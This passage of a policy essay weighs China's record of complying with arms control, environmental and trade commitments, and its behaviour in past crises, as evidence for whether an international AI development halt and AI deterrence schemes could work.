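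In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of preparing for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking the nuclear test ban. The 2025 U.S. compliance report had listed only a continuing concern. China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing, which President Trump had announced in October 2025.

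American officials put the alleged explosion at 10 tons, about a fiftieth of the roughly 500 tons that the treaty's sensors can reliably detect. The sensors recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, but the head of the monitoring organization said these data alone were not enough to establish the cause. The Norwegian foundation NORSAR found a signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's old test site. The signal's shape was consistent with an explosion, but an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. International Business Times UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* (2026) reports that satellite images reviewed by the think tank CSIS were also inconclusive.

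DiNanno says China hid its tests by "decoupling", or setting off the explosion inside a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academies that Liang cites, a cavity in rock like that at Lop Nur reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If 10 tons was the apparent yield, the actual yield could have been 200 to 400 tons, enough to help improve some weapon designs. A true 10-ton test would have been useful mainly for checking safety and developing simple low-yield devices.

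China's cooperation with nuclear test monitoring is also in dispute. China's white paper lists six monitoring stations certified since 2016, but PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* reports that the United States accused China in 2020 of blocking the monitoring organization's access to its seismic sensors. Both could be true, because a station can be certified and still not send its data.

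By September 2026 the two governments were quietly discussing the alleged test. CNN reported that they had talked about visiting each other's nuclear sites and that China had raised the idea first, a claim repeated in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Chinese officials denied proposing such visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The US mission to the United Nations, announcing a public event for October 8, called the norm against nuclear testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". That makes visits harder to arrange, though they would be the obvious way to settle whether the test took place.

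The public evidence makes the accusation plausible but doesn't prove it. No one disputes that China's large tests, which anyone could have detected, stopped in 1996.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most intrusive inspections China has accepted. International inspectors visited China 701 times between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and the end of 2024, or about 25 times a year. Of these visits, 508 were to civilian factories, because many ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons. China says it has received more inspections than any other country, which mostly reflects the size of its chemical industry.

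These numbers come from the Chinese government, and they measure access rather than compliance. But they show that China tolerates routine foreign inspections of commercially sensitive plants. In November 2024, however, the United States criticized China's interest in toxins and in drug-based agents that could serve as weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which China joined in 1984, has no inspectors. Instead, members promise to exchange information every year, and China has done so since 1989. The State Department believes that China had an offensive program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and that it turned ricin, anthrax, plague and other agents into weapons. If so, the program continued for several years after China joined the treaty. China has never declared such a program, and American officials have no information showing that China destroyed what it had made.

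The US State Department also worries about current research at Chinese military medical institutions, including work on marine toxins that China leaves out of its annual reports. But this research might serve medicine or defense, which the Biological Weapons Convention permits. The department lists China as a "concern", whereas it finds Russia and North Korea in violation. China says it wants a binding protocol with effective verification. The United States left negotiations on one in 2001, so nobody has tested whether China would accept it in practice.

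### The nuclear limits China refuses

China has about 600 nuclear warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030, according to Peach (2026) of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. China has never accepted a limit on their number. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires it to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament but sets no warhead limit or deadline.

Chinese diplomats argue that the countries with the most weapons should cut first. One of them called demands for three-way talks with Washington and Moscow "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible", quoted in the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The United States and Russia each have several thousand warheads, so a common ceiling well above China's total would require no cuts from China now but would restrict its plans, while a freeze would leave it permanently behind. China says in the white paper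 that all nuclear powers should join disarmament talks "when conditions are ripe".

Sun Xiaobo, the head of China's disarmament department, said in April 2026 that China "has no interest" in talks on strategic stability because it sees them as an American attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament onto others (Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*). The following month, Trump said he had received "a very positive response" in Beijing when he raised denuclearization, but China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement about the visit (Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, 2026).

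Chinese military writers express the same suspicion. McGuire reports that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. The word sounds more hostile in English than in China, where the Party also uses it for campaigns against corruption, poverty and floods. But the idea behind it is a serious obstacle to an agreement. An officer who thinks this way will first consider which side a limit favors, and an AI halt that began with the United States ahead would look to him much like a way to protect the American lead.

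China is also secretive about its arsenal. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks greater transparency was never likely. In the white paper, China argues that openness about intentions matters most, and offers its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as its main evidence. Other countries cannot verify this promise before a war. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found little in the white paper to explain why the arsenal is growing.

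China and the United States have argued even about how much notice to give of missile tests. On July 6, 2026, China launched a nuclear-capable missile from a submarine into the Pacific. An American official complained that the countries China warned had "only two hours' notice at best", while a Chinese diplomat said the notice was sufficient (*US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean*, 2026). China had not promised the United States any particular amount of notice, so the short warning was at worst bad practice.

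Refusing a limit is different from accepting one and cheating, because a government that refuses to make promises it does not intend to keep is in one respect more reliable than one that makes them anyway. McGuire treats both refusal and cheating as evidence that China would be an unreliable partner.

### Ozone and carbon

China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and agreed to stop producing CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Other countries helped pay for this, partly by providing $150 million through the treaty's fund to close Chinese CFC factories. China ended nearly all production in 2007, more than two years early.

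But after 2012, the world's emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, began to rise, although reported production was close to zero. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported the rise in *Nature* in 2018. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of it to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, an increase that accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. Chinese foam makers told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better.

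Chinese officials at first said that the illegal production they had found was too small to explain the rise. But they inspected factories across the country and prosecuted offenders, and the emissions fell quickly. By 2019 eastern China was emitting about 5,000 tonnes a year, no more than before the increase, as Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported in 2021.

This is the clearest example of China correcting a serious breach. There is no good evidence that the central government ordered the production, and the government had little reason to protect a few foam makers once foreign scientists had traced the pollution. But the increase lasted about six years. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, whereas Scher and colleagues fear that a secret AI project could reach superintelligence much sooner.

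The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own climate target. It requires countries to report on their progress but does not legally oblige them to meet their targets. China promised to raise its wind and solar capacity to at least 1,200 gigawatts by 2030 and reached that level in 2024. It also pledged to cut the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output by more than 65% from 2005 levels by 2030, but independent analysts judged that progress on this pledge fell well behind schedule after the pandemic.

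China expected to build a lot of solar power anyway, because its companies dominate the industry. The wind and solar target is therefore good evidence that China can carry out a plan it likes, but little evidence about whether it would give up something it wanted.

### Trade promises

When China entered the World Trade Organization in 2001, it changed thousands of laws and regulations and accepted binding rulings on disputes. Governments that win a case can eventually impose retaliatory tariffs if the loser does not comply. In 2018, James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute examined 22 completed disputes against China. China had taken some step toward opening its market in all but one, which the complainant had not pursued.

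The steps China takes to comply with World Trade Organization rulings can be small. After losing a case over its limits on exports of rare earths, minerals used in magnets and electronics, China abolished the quotas in 2015. A decade later it restricted exports again through a licensing system, and several contributors to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describe the global effects. The organization also ruled in 2012 that China was discriminating against foreign payment-card companies. American Express received permission to process payments in yuan only in 2020, when Chinese services already dominated the market.

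The legal scholar Timothy Webster calls this "paper compliance", because China changes the rule a panel has ruled against but often keeps the policy behind it. China also did not report any of its local governments' subsidies to the organization until 2016, although the rules required it to do so from the start. China could comply with an AI agreement in the same way. If a treaty capped the size of a training run, for example, a laboratory could split the work into several runs that were each under the cap.

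In the Phase One agreement of January 2020, which paused a trade war with the Trump administration, China promised to buy $200 billion of American goods and services over two years on top of 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics found that it bought about 58% of the total it had committed to, and none of the additional $200 billion. It came closest to its target in farm products, at 83%.

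Bad luck does not excuse the whole shortfall. The pandemic disrupted trade, the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX reduced aircraft sales, and the targets were unrealistic from the start, but US exports to China never reached even the 2017 baseline over the two years. The shortfall was visible without inspections because both governments publish monthly trade figures, but Washington did not impose the penalties the agreement allowed.

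The agreement also had more than 50 pages of commitments, mostly by China, on subjects such as intellectual property and market access for American food. One ChinaFile contributor thinks it failed to rebalance trade but improved some Chinese policies. China apparently found it easier to change regulations than to buy goods its economy did not need.

### Hacking and the South China Sea

In September 2015 Xi Jinping and President Obama promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies, or knowingly support such theft. The promise did not mention ordinary espionage. It also created no inspectors, so checking compliance depended on what victims and intelligence agencies could detect.

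Hacking from China seemed to fall for a while, but the promise may not have been the reason. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful intrusions by groups in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline had begun in mid-2014, well before the promise and soon after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. Xi was also reorganizing the army, and some hackers may have become harder to catch. In late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, and American prosecutors charged two more hackers, who they said worked for the Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

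China openly defied a binding ruling on the South China Sea. It had ratified the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, and the Philippines challenged China's claims there through the treaty's arbitration procedure. In July 2016 a tribunal found no legal basis for China's claims to historic rights over resources within the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the sea. It also found that China had interfered with Philippine fishing and damaged coral reefs by building artificial islands.

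China had refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about sovereignty and sea boundaries, which the tribunal had no power to decide. It called the ruling "null and void". The tribunal had already rejected most of China's objection, and the treaty makes such rulings binding even on a party that doesn't take part. In 2019 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project at CSIS, judged that China was complying with only 2 of the 11 parts of the ruling it examined. Great powers often resist such rulings, which is a concern for any AI agreement between two of them.

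### When China keeps its promises

Whether others can check explains only part of China's record of compliance. It explains the contrast between chemical weapons, where inspectors visit regularly, and cyber theft, which is difficult to prove. But China also failed to comply on trade and in building artificial islands, even though everyone could see the trade figures and the islands. The burdens of compliance listed in the table below are rough judgments.

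| Commitment | Chance of detecting a breach | Cost of compliance to China | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons ban | Good | Low | Regular inspections; some American concerns |
| Biological weapons ban | Poor | Unclear | Alleged past program never declared |
| Nuclear test ban | Good, except for very small tests | Fairly high | Large tests stopped; one small test alleged |
| Missile export pledges | Moderate | Moderate | State transfers mostly stopped; company sales continued |
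| Ban on CFCs | Good, but slow | Low | Illegal production, then correction |
| Trade rulings | Good | Varied | Usually some compliance, often late or narrow |
| Phase One purchases | Very good | High | About 58% of the target |
| Cyber-theft pledge | Moderate | High | A temporary decline |
| South China Sea ruling | Very good | Very high | Open rejection |

China's compliance was worst when keeping a commitment required a large sacrifice and nobody was willing to punish a breach. Detecting violations helped most when the violators were companies that Beijing could do without, or when a foreign government was ready to respond with tariffs or sanctions. There are only nine cases, and several have more than one explanation.

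Studies of the earlier record also found it mixed. In *China's Compliance in Global Affairs* (2006), Gerald Chan judged China's compliance better in trade, arms control and the environment than in human rights. Ann Kent's *Beyond Compliance* (2007) found China more dependable in obeying a treaty's rules than in cooperating with its purpose. *China, the United States, and Global Order* (2011), by Rosemary Foot and Andrew Walter, found that both countries followed international norms selectively, though China's behavior had moved closer to many of them since the 1980s.

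In *Social States* (2008), the most hopeful account, Alastair Iain Johnston argues that China sometimes accepted limits that did not serve its material interests, partly because its diplomats cared about China's image and disliked being isolated. The test ban is one of his main examples. China had carried out only 45 nuclear tests, while the United States had carried out more than 1,000 and knew far more about designing warheads. The ban preserved that advantage, and China accepted it without being paid to.

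All four books appeared before Xi came to power in 2012. Most of the worst episodes, including the rejected ruling, the return to cyber theft and the rapid growth of the nuclear arsenal, have happened since. China is also much stronger now and may care less about foreign disapproval. But under Xi, China also corrected the CFC-11 problem and underwent hundreds of the chemical inspections.

China's compliance record is hard to interpret because countries choose which treaties to join. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high rates of compliance often mean little, because governments tend to sign agreements that ask them to do roughly what they would have done anyway. China's white paper can truthfully list many treaties that China has kept without showing that it would keep one that required a large change in its behavior. A list of disputes, on the other hand, understates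 China's compliance, because routine compliance rarely makes the news.

The most informative cases are those in which China made a real sacrifice when it signed, or in which keeping its promise later became harder. These include the test ban and entry into the World Trade Organization. China's record on both is fairly good, though it signed the test ban only after finishing its planned tests, and it gained enormous benefits from joining the trade organization. The cyber pledge also became harder to keep as relations with the United States worsened, and China's record on it is poor.

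### Is the record poor?

McGuire's word fits the cyber pledge, the Phase One purchases and the South China Sea ruling, none of which is arms control. On arms control, the public evidence supports calling China's record "mixed". Chinese companies' missile sales are his best example, and the ring magnets are another. The biological program would be a serious breach if American intelligence is right. The chemical inspections and three decades without a large nuclear test count in China's favor. As a former official, McGuire may have seen secret evidence that would justify a harsher judgment, but he does not say that he has.

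He also says that any agreement limiting China's AI would be impossible to verify. That is hard to reconcile with his expectation that China would comply once the United States has a longer lead, for fear that better American models would catch it cheating. The record gives some support to his expectation that China would comply, because American sanctions and prosecutions seem to have changed Chinese behavior on missiles and hacking. It gives less support to his view that a large American lead would make China sign in the first place, since China is far behind the United States in nuclear warheads and has responded by building more.

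### The closest precedents for an AI halt

MIRI finds none of the usual arms control comparisons satisfactory for its proposed treaty as a whole, and prefers to compare it to wartime alliances. For the narrower question of whether China would comply, different parts of the treaty resemble different cases.

The test ban is the closest match for the limit on training runs. Both stop a country from developing a powerful technology, both begin while China is behind, and both have a threshold below which cheating is hard to detect. China signed the test ban and then stopped its large tests, which is encouraging. But a country can keep a working nuclear deterrent for decades without testing, whereas a halt on AI would delay economic benefits that China badly wants. A secret training run might also bring a very large advantage, unlike a small secret nuclear test.

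China's refusal to limit its nuclear warheads is the most discouraging precedent for an agreement on AI, because AI could be at least as valuable militarily and China would again be asked to accept a limit while it is weaker than the United States. The refusal suggests that China would want the United States to give something up first, or would insist on equal limits.

Inspecting data centers would be most like inspecting chemical plants. China has accepted that foreigners may inspect commercial facilities to check that a useful technology is not being turned into a weapon. But the chemical inspectors work for an international organization, and Scher and colleagues want American officials inside Chinese data centers. Inspecting training code would also reveal more of each country's secrets to the other than inspecting a fertilizer plant would.

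The research ban looks more like the biological weapons treaty. An algorithm that makes medical AI cheaper might also make a superintelligence cheaper, just as a toxin study might help either a hospital or an army. After more than forty years, American officials still cannot tell the purpose of the work at some Chinese laboratories. Interviewing scientists and placing auditors in laboratories would help, but the biological weapons treaty provides for neither, so there is no record to show how China would respond to them.

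AI may be easier to police than trade because fewer organizations are involved. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up in a student essay contest, estimates that perhaps two dozen organizations in the United States and China work at the frontier of AI, compared with 50,000 exporters affected by earlier trade controls. The two governments could summon the heads of all these laboratories. This would help, but missile technology also comes from fairly few suppliers, and Beijing left most of Washington's complaints about those suppliers unresolved.

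An AI treaty would differ from all these precedents most in how quickly breaches would have to be corrected. It took about six years to end the CFC-11 emissions and eight for American Express to get its license, and no one has settled what happened at Lop Nur in 2020. If China corrected a breach of an AI treaty that slowly, the United States could lose its lead of six to twelve months before enforcement had any effect. The treaty would therefore need agreed penalties that begin within weeks and inspection rights that apply from the first day. The test ban's inspection rights still don't apply, thirty years after China signed it.

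## How China behaves in crises and uses hotlines

Mutual deterrence relies more on China's leaders staying calm when they suspect an attack than on China keeping its promises. China has faced something like MAIM's threat of sabotage twice, when the United States considered attacking its nuclear program in the early 1960s and when the Soviet Union threatened to do so in 1969. China kept the program both times. Its later crises with the United States were less dangerous, but they show how long Americans may have to wait before anyone in Beijing will talk to them.

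### American plans to attack China's nuclear program

In January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan, Mao Zedong decided to build a nuclear bomb. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) quotes him telling the Politburo a year later that China had to have one "if we don't want to be bullied". American threats were therefore part of the reason China started its nuclear program.

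President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. Burr and Richelson (2000) show in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that his administration looked into air attacks, covert action and a commando raid from Taiwan. Kennedy wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane". According to a diary entry printed in Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), an "accidental drop" came up at a White House meeting in June 1963. Kennedy hoped the Soviets would help, but they refused.

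The argument continued under President Johnson. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. In September 1964 Pentagon official Henry Rowen argued that a limited non-nuclear air attack could destroy two key installations and delay China by two to five years. He thought Beijing might well say nothing if the attack was secret. Robert Johnson of the State Department replied that one attack would only buy time and that repeating it two or three times would be very difficult. Both arguments, recorded in a memo by White House aide Robert Komer, closely resemble later ones about attacking data centers.

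The president's top advisers had already decided on September 15 that they would rather let China test than attack it unprovoked. *Memorandum for the Record* (McCone, 1964) describes a lunch that day at which Secretary of State Dean Rusk saw little point in learning the exact date of the test, since he knew of nothing he would do about it. The advisers sounded out Moscow once more, and the Soviet ambassador again showed no interest.

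American officials also misunderstood the program they were thinking of attacking. The CIA expected a plutonium bomb and in August 1964 thought a test unlikely before 1965. China instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that the CIA believed was behind schedule. Burr and Richelson report that workers at another site, Jiuquan, had assembled a complete test device by August 19. A September attack on Lanzhou and on Baotou, where the CIA believed there was a plutonium reactor, would probably have come too late to stop the first explosion on October 16.

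In mid-September 1964, Chinese officials were divided over whether to test the country's first nuclear bomb in October or wait until spring. Mao chose the earlier date, saying that "since it will scare people, let's do it earlier" (ThePrint, *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from a book by Taylor Fravel). Five days before the test, Premier Zhou Enlai asked the general staff to check air defenses and another official to make sure that data and equipment were moved to safety (*Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al*, 1964).

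When China's leaders thought an attack was possible in 1964, they hurried and protected what they had. They later put most of their nuclear missiles in tunnels and silos, and then on trucks and submarines. But 1964 was not a full test of deterrence, because Washington never threatened to bomb China if it didn't stop.

### The Soviet threats of 1969

By 1969 China and the Soviet Union, former allies, were enemies. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010), a study for the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organization, reconstructs the crisis from Chinese, Soviet and American records. On March 2, about 300 Chinese soldiers who had hidden overnight on Zhenbao, a disputed river island, helped ambush a Soviet border patrol. Mao meant to deter Moscow by showing that China would fight. Soviet leaders saw an unpredictable neighbor attacking a far stronger country, and on March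 15 their forces fought back with tanks, aircraft and rockets.

Six days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao on a direct line left over from the alliance. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. The Chinese government then told Moscow that a direct line was "no longer advantageous" and that the Soviets should use diplomatic channels.

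The next day Mao told Zhou to prepare for negotiations, so the refusal did not mean he had ruled them out. But when Moscow proposed border talks in April, Beijing asked it to "calm down a little". In May, China agreed to discuss shipping on the border rivers. It would discuss the border itself only if Moscow first admitted that the old border treaties were unequal, which Chinese leaders surely knew it would not do.

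Soviet radio broadcasts had been hinting at nuclear attack since March, but Chinese leaders dismissed them as bluster. They changed their minds in August, when Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in a border ambush and Soviet officials asked foreign governments, including the United States, how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. On August 27, the CIA director told reporters about some of these inquiries. China immediately began preparing for war, and on September 11 Zhou met Kosygin at Beijing's airport, almost six months after the refused call.

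The meeting made Chinese leaders more suspicious. Kosygin said he did not want war, but when Politburo members studied the minutes, they noticed that he had never specifically ruled out a nuclear strike. Mao and his defense minister, Lin Biao, concluded that the visit was a smokescreen. They expected an attack on October 1, and when none came, they took that as a sign that it was still coming. Mao and other leaders left Beijing before the Soviet negotiators were due. On October 18, without asking Mao first, Lin put China's nuclear forces on full alert, the only time China has done so. His order included a type of missile that was not yet in service.

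The negotiators met on October 20 without incident. Gerson considers this a rare success for nuclear threats because they forced China to talk. The threats won no other concessions. China, which had tested two nuclear devices in September, kept its weapons program, and the border talks went on for decades. Gerson also found no evidence that Moscow had seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, so the threat that put Chinese missiles on alert was probably a bluff.

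### Four crises with the United States

On the night of May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location. Crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military contacts and talks on arms control and human rights. A direct telephone line had linked the two presidents since 1998, but Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call until May 14, after Clinton had apologized in public. The United States later paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building, and military contacts resumed early in 2000.

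Many Chinese people never believed that the bombing was a mistake. The 1963 discussion of an "accidental drop" makes their suspicion easier to understand, though it isn't evidence of what happened in 1999.

On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese military airfield without permission. American diplomats in Beijing telephoned for hours without getting an answer, and about half a day passed before the ambassador met a senior Chinese diplomat. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after the United States wrote that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance. China returned the plane in pieces in July.

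After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired missiles over and around the island, and Chinese military leaders did not return calls from their American counterparts. Within days Beijing canceled three sets of military talks, including those on safety at sea, and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and other subjects. Presidents Xi and Biden met in Indonesia that November, but regular military contacts resumed only after they met again in California a year later. The two countries' top generals spoke in December 2023, 16 months after Pelosi's visit.

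During this freeze, on February 4, 2023, an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was for weather research. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the defense chiefs. The Chinese minister, Wei Fenghe, declined, and his ministry said the United States had not created "the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. The two countries' defense chiefs held no call until April 2024, by which time China had a new minister. Diplomats kept talking. Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke to Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, the day before the shootdown and met him in Munich two weeks after it.

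None of these four crises led to fighting between China and the United States. China was careful about using force, even when Americans had killed its citizens, but it was much less careful about staying in contact.

### Why the phone goes unanswered

In *Managing Sino-American Crises* (2006), which he edited with the Chinese scholar Zhang Tuosheng, Michael Swaine describes a system in which a few top leaders have to agree on a position before anyone else can speak, so a general or diplomat who answers the phone earlier isn't allowed to say anything. The leaders may also have bad information. In 2001, for example, the military on Hainan reported that the slow American plane had veered into the Chinese fighter. On this reading, China's silence results from a slow bureaucracy and is not a deliberate signal.

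The other reading is that China stays silent to bargain. Refusing the call shows anger and presses the caller to apologize, while taking it would suggest that relations were normal. Chinese officials have also compared crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage a reckless driver to speed. They think American ships and planes would operate closer to China if a phone call could always clear up an accident.

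The slow-bureaucracy explanation fits the first hours of the 2001 crisis well, but not a delay of months. Even in 1999, the Party's top leaders met within a day of the bombing, and Hu Jintao, then vice president, gave a televised speech on May 9, so they had a position by then. Jiang still waited five more days to speak to Clinton. In 1969 and 2023 Chinese officials said openly why they were refusing, and in 2022 they published a list of the talks they were canceling. A reasonable guess is that China is silent at first because no one has decided what to say, and stays silent because its leaders find silence useful.

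More equipment would therefore not solve the problem. The two defense ministries have had their own link since 2008, in addition to the presidential line. The two militaries have met about safety at sea since the late 1990s and have had written rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014. But officials usually arrange calls on the defense link in advance, and either side can decline. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's Asia coordinator, said in 2021 that a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room a couple of times.

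The link has worked at least once when it could have mattered a great deal. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese officials feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and told him no attack was coming. He called again in January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. Li took both calls, perhaps because Milley was offering reassurance and neither call followed an incident that had publicly embarrassed Beijing.

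The U.S. and Chinese militaries are now trying to improve these arrangements. Their crisis communication group met for the fourth time in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). The two governments have also agreed on a separate channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither step would stop a future Chinese government from refusing calls as a political signal.

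### Controlling a war

Chinese military writers use the term "war control" (战争控制) for preventing a war, limiting its size and intensity, and ending it on favorable terms. Political leaders are supposed to stay in charge throughout. In principle this fits MAIM's escalation ladder, since both assume that governments can choose how far to go and then stop.

But these writers also tell commanders to seize the initiative early, because a side that only reacts cannot control anything. *Managing Conflict* (2016), by Alison Kaufman and Daniel Hartnett of the Center for Naval Analyses, found that such texts recommend some steps as calming or limiting that an opponent could easily see as escalation. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, found that Chinese writers paid little attention to unintended escalation. Both problems appeared at Zhenbao, where Mao ordered one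 limited attack to prevent a larger conflict and brought on seven months of fighting and nuclear threats.

Vocabulary also causes trouble. Gerson notes that the usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, refers to intimidating someone by military means, and includes forcing them to do what you want. An American official might call a threat against Chinese data centers purely defensive, but a Chinese officer would hear it as coercion.

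*Dangerous Confidence?* (2019) draws on interviews with Chinese experts by Fravel and Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist who studies China's strategy. The experts doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had started, but were quite sure that a conventional war with the United States would stay conventional. That confidence could make them too bold in a conventional conflict, even though their doubt about controlling a nuclear war should make them cautious about using nuclear weapons.

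Cunningham's *Strategic Substitution* (2022) argues that the Belgrade bombing convinced Chinese leaders that they lacked ways to put pressure on the United States without nuclear threats, so they turned to offensive cyber weapons. At first the military planned to threaten large, damaging attacks. Around 2014, as China's own networks became more vulnerable, it moved toward tighter central control and more measured operations. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had positioned themselves inside US power, water and transport networks, apparently to be ready for a future conflict. China therefore has the means for the sabotage on the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, and it seems to become more cautious as it has more to lose.

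### Has China had its Cuban missile crisis?

McGuire thinks China is reluctant to limit weapons partly because its leaders have never experienced anything like the Cuban missile crisis. He says that crisis gave American and Soviet leaders "a visceral sense of responsibility" to prevent a catastrophe.

In the autumn of 1969, China's leaders believed that a nuclear attack might be days away, so they left Beijing and put their missiles on alert. If fear alone taught governments to value hotlines and arms control, that crisis should have taught China to value them.

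China drew a different lesson from its 1969 crisis with the Soviet Union than Washington and Moscow drew from the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 both sides were frightened, and both concluded that they needed a faster way to talk, partly because one of Khrushchev's most important letters had taken about half a day to reach Kennedy. In 1969 only China was badly frightened, and its leaders concluded that they needed more shelters, safer missiles and better relations with the United States. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. China and Russia did agree in 1994 not to aim nuclear missiles at each other, and in 2009 to notify each other of missile launches, but these agreements came 25 and 40 years after the crisis, when relations had become friendly for other reasons.

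McGuire has a better case if he means that no living Chinese leader has had to manage such a crisis, but the same is true of American leaders. Xi was 16 during the 1969 alert, and Trump was 16 during the Cuban missile crisis.

McGuire rejects the option of waiting for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing. The two crises suggest that a scare works better when both countries share it. Both governments might want limits if a Chinese and an American model nearly escaped control at the same time, but if an American cyberattack nearly destroyed a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would be more likely to protect its next one from attack, for example by building it inside a mountain.

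### What the record means for deterrence over AI

The history supports the claim behind MAIM that China responds to threats it believes. In 1969 it ignored public Soviet broadcasts but acted on quiet Soviet inquiries to foreign governments, which were backed by fighting on the border. If American officials announced their red lines in speeches, Beijing might take them for propaganda, but a more convincing threat could cause panic.

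The evidence that a threat would make China stop a strategic program is much weaker. Moscow's threats got China to negotiate, which is a far smaller concession than giving up such a program. Confrontations with stronger countries led China to start its bomb program in 1955, to protect its missiles better after 1969 and to build new kinds of weapons after 1999. A frontier AI project could be different if Chinese leaders feared that the technology itself could turn on them, a fear they did not have about their own bomb.

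MAIM also depends on China being willing to attack. At Zhenbao, its leaders used limited force against a much stronger nuclear power, which makes Delaney's prediction of Chinese sabotage more plausible. But China did not attack India's nuclear program before or after India's tests of 1974 and 1998. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered preventive strikes on China and held back, partly because they could not be sure of destroying everything and feared a long war. This restraint fits RAND's judgment that preventive war over AI is unlikely.

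Attacking a data center would be less shocking than attacking a nuclear plant because it would release no radiation and might kill no one, so the fears that restrained Johnson and his advisers would be weaker. A cyberattack could also stay secret. Jiang faced an angry public in 1999, but a government whose training run had mysteriously failed could choose to say nothing, as Rowen expected in 1964. When China has caught American hackers, or says it has, it has usually responded with public accusations. In 2022 it accused the National Security Agency of breaking into a university that does military research, and in 2025 of attacking the center that keeps China's official time. These were mostly cases of alleged spying, though, and a government that thought its future depended on an AI project might react very differently to sabotage.

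Secrecy also makes mistakes more likely. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and Chinese leaders who had been told to expect sabotage might not believe an American denial. In 1969, China's leaders did not believe Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin when he truthfully said he did not want war. They took the lack of an attack as evidence that one was coming. Leaders expecting sabotage could likewise become suspicious of a data center that kept working normally.

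An attacker who wanted a covert strike to serve as a warning would have to tell the victim who had done it and what would make it stop. American officials would have to deliver that message when Beijing was angry and least likely to take their calls. Half a day's delay, as in 2001, would probably be tolerable. A freeze as long as the one after Pelosi's visit could last through much of a runaway AI self-improvement process, even at the pace Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

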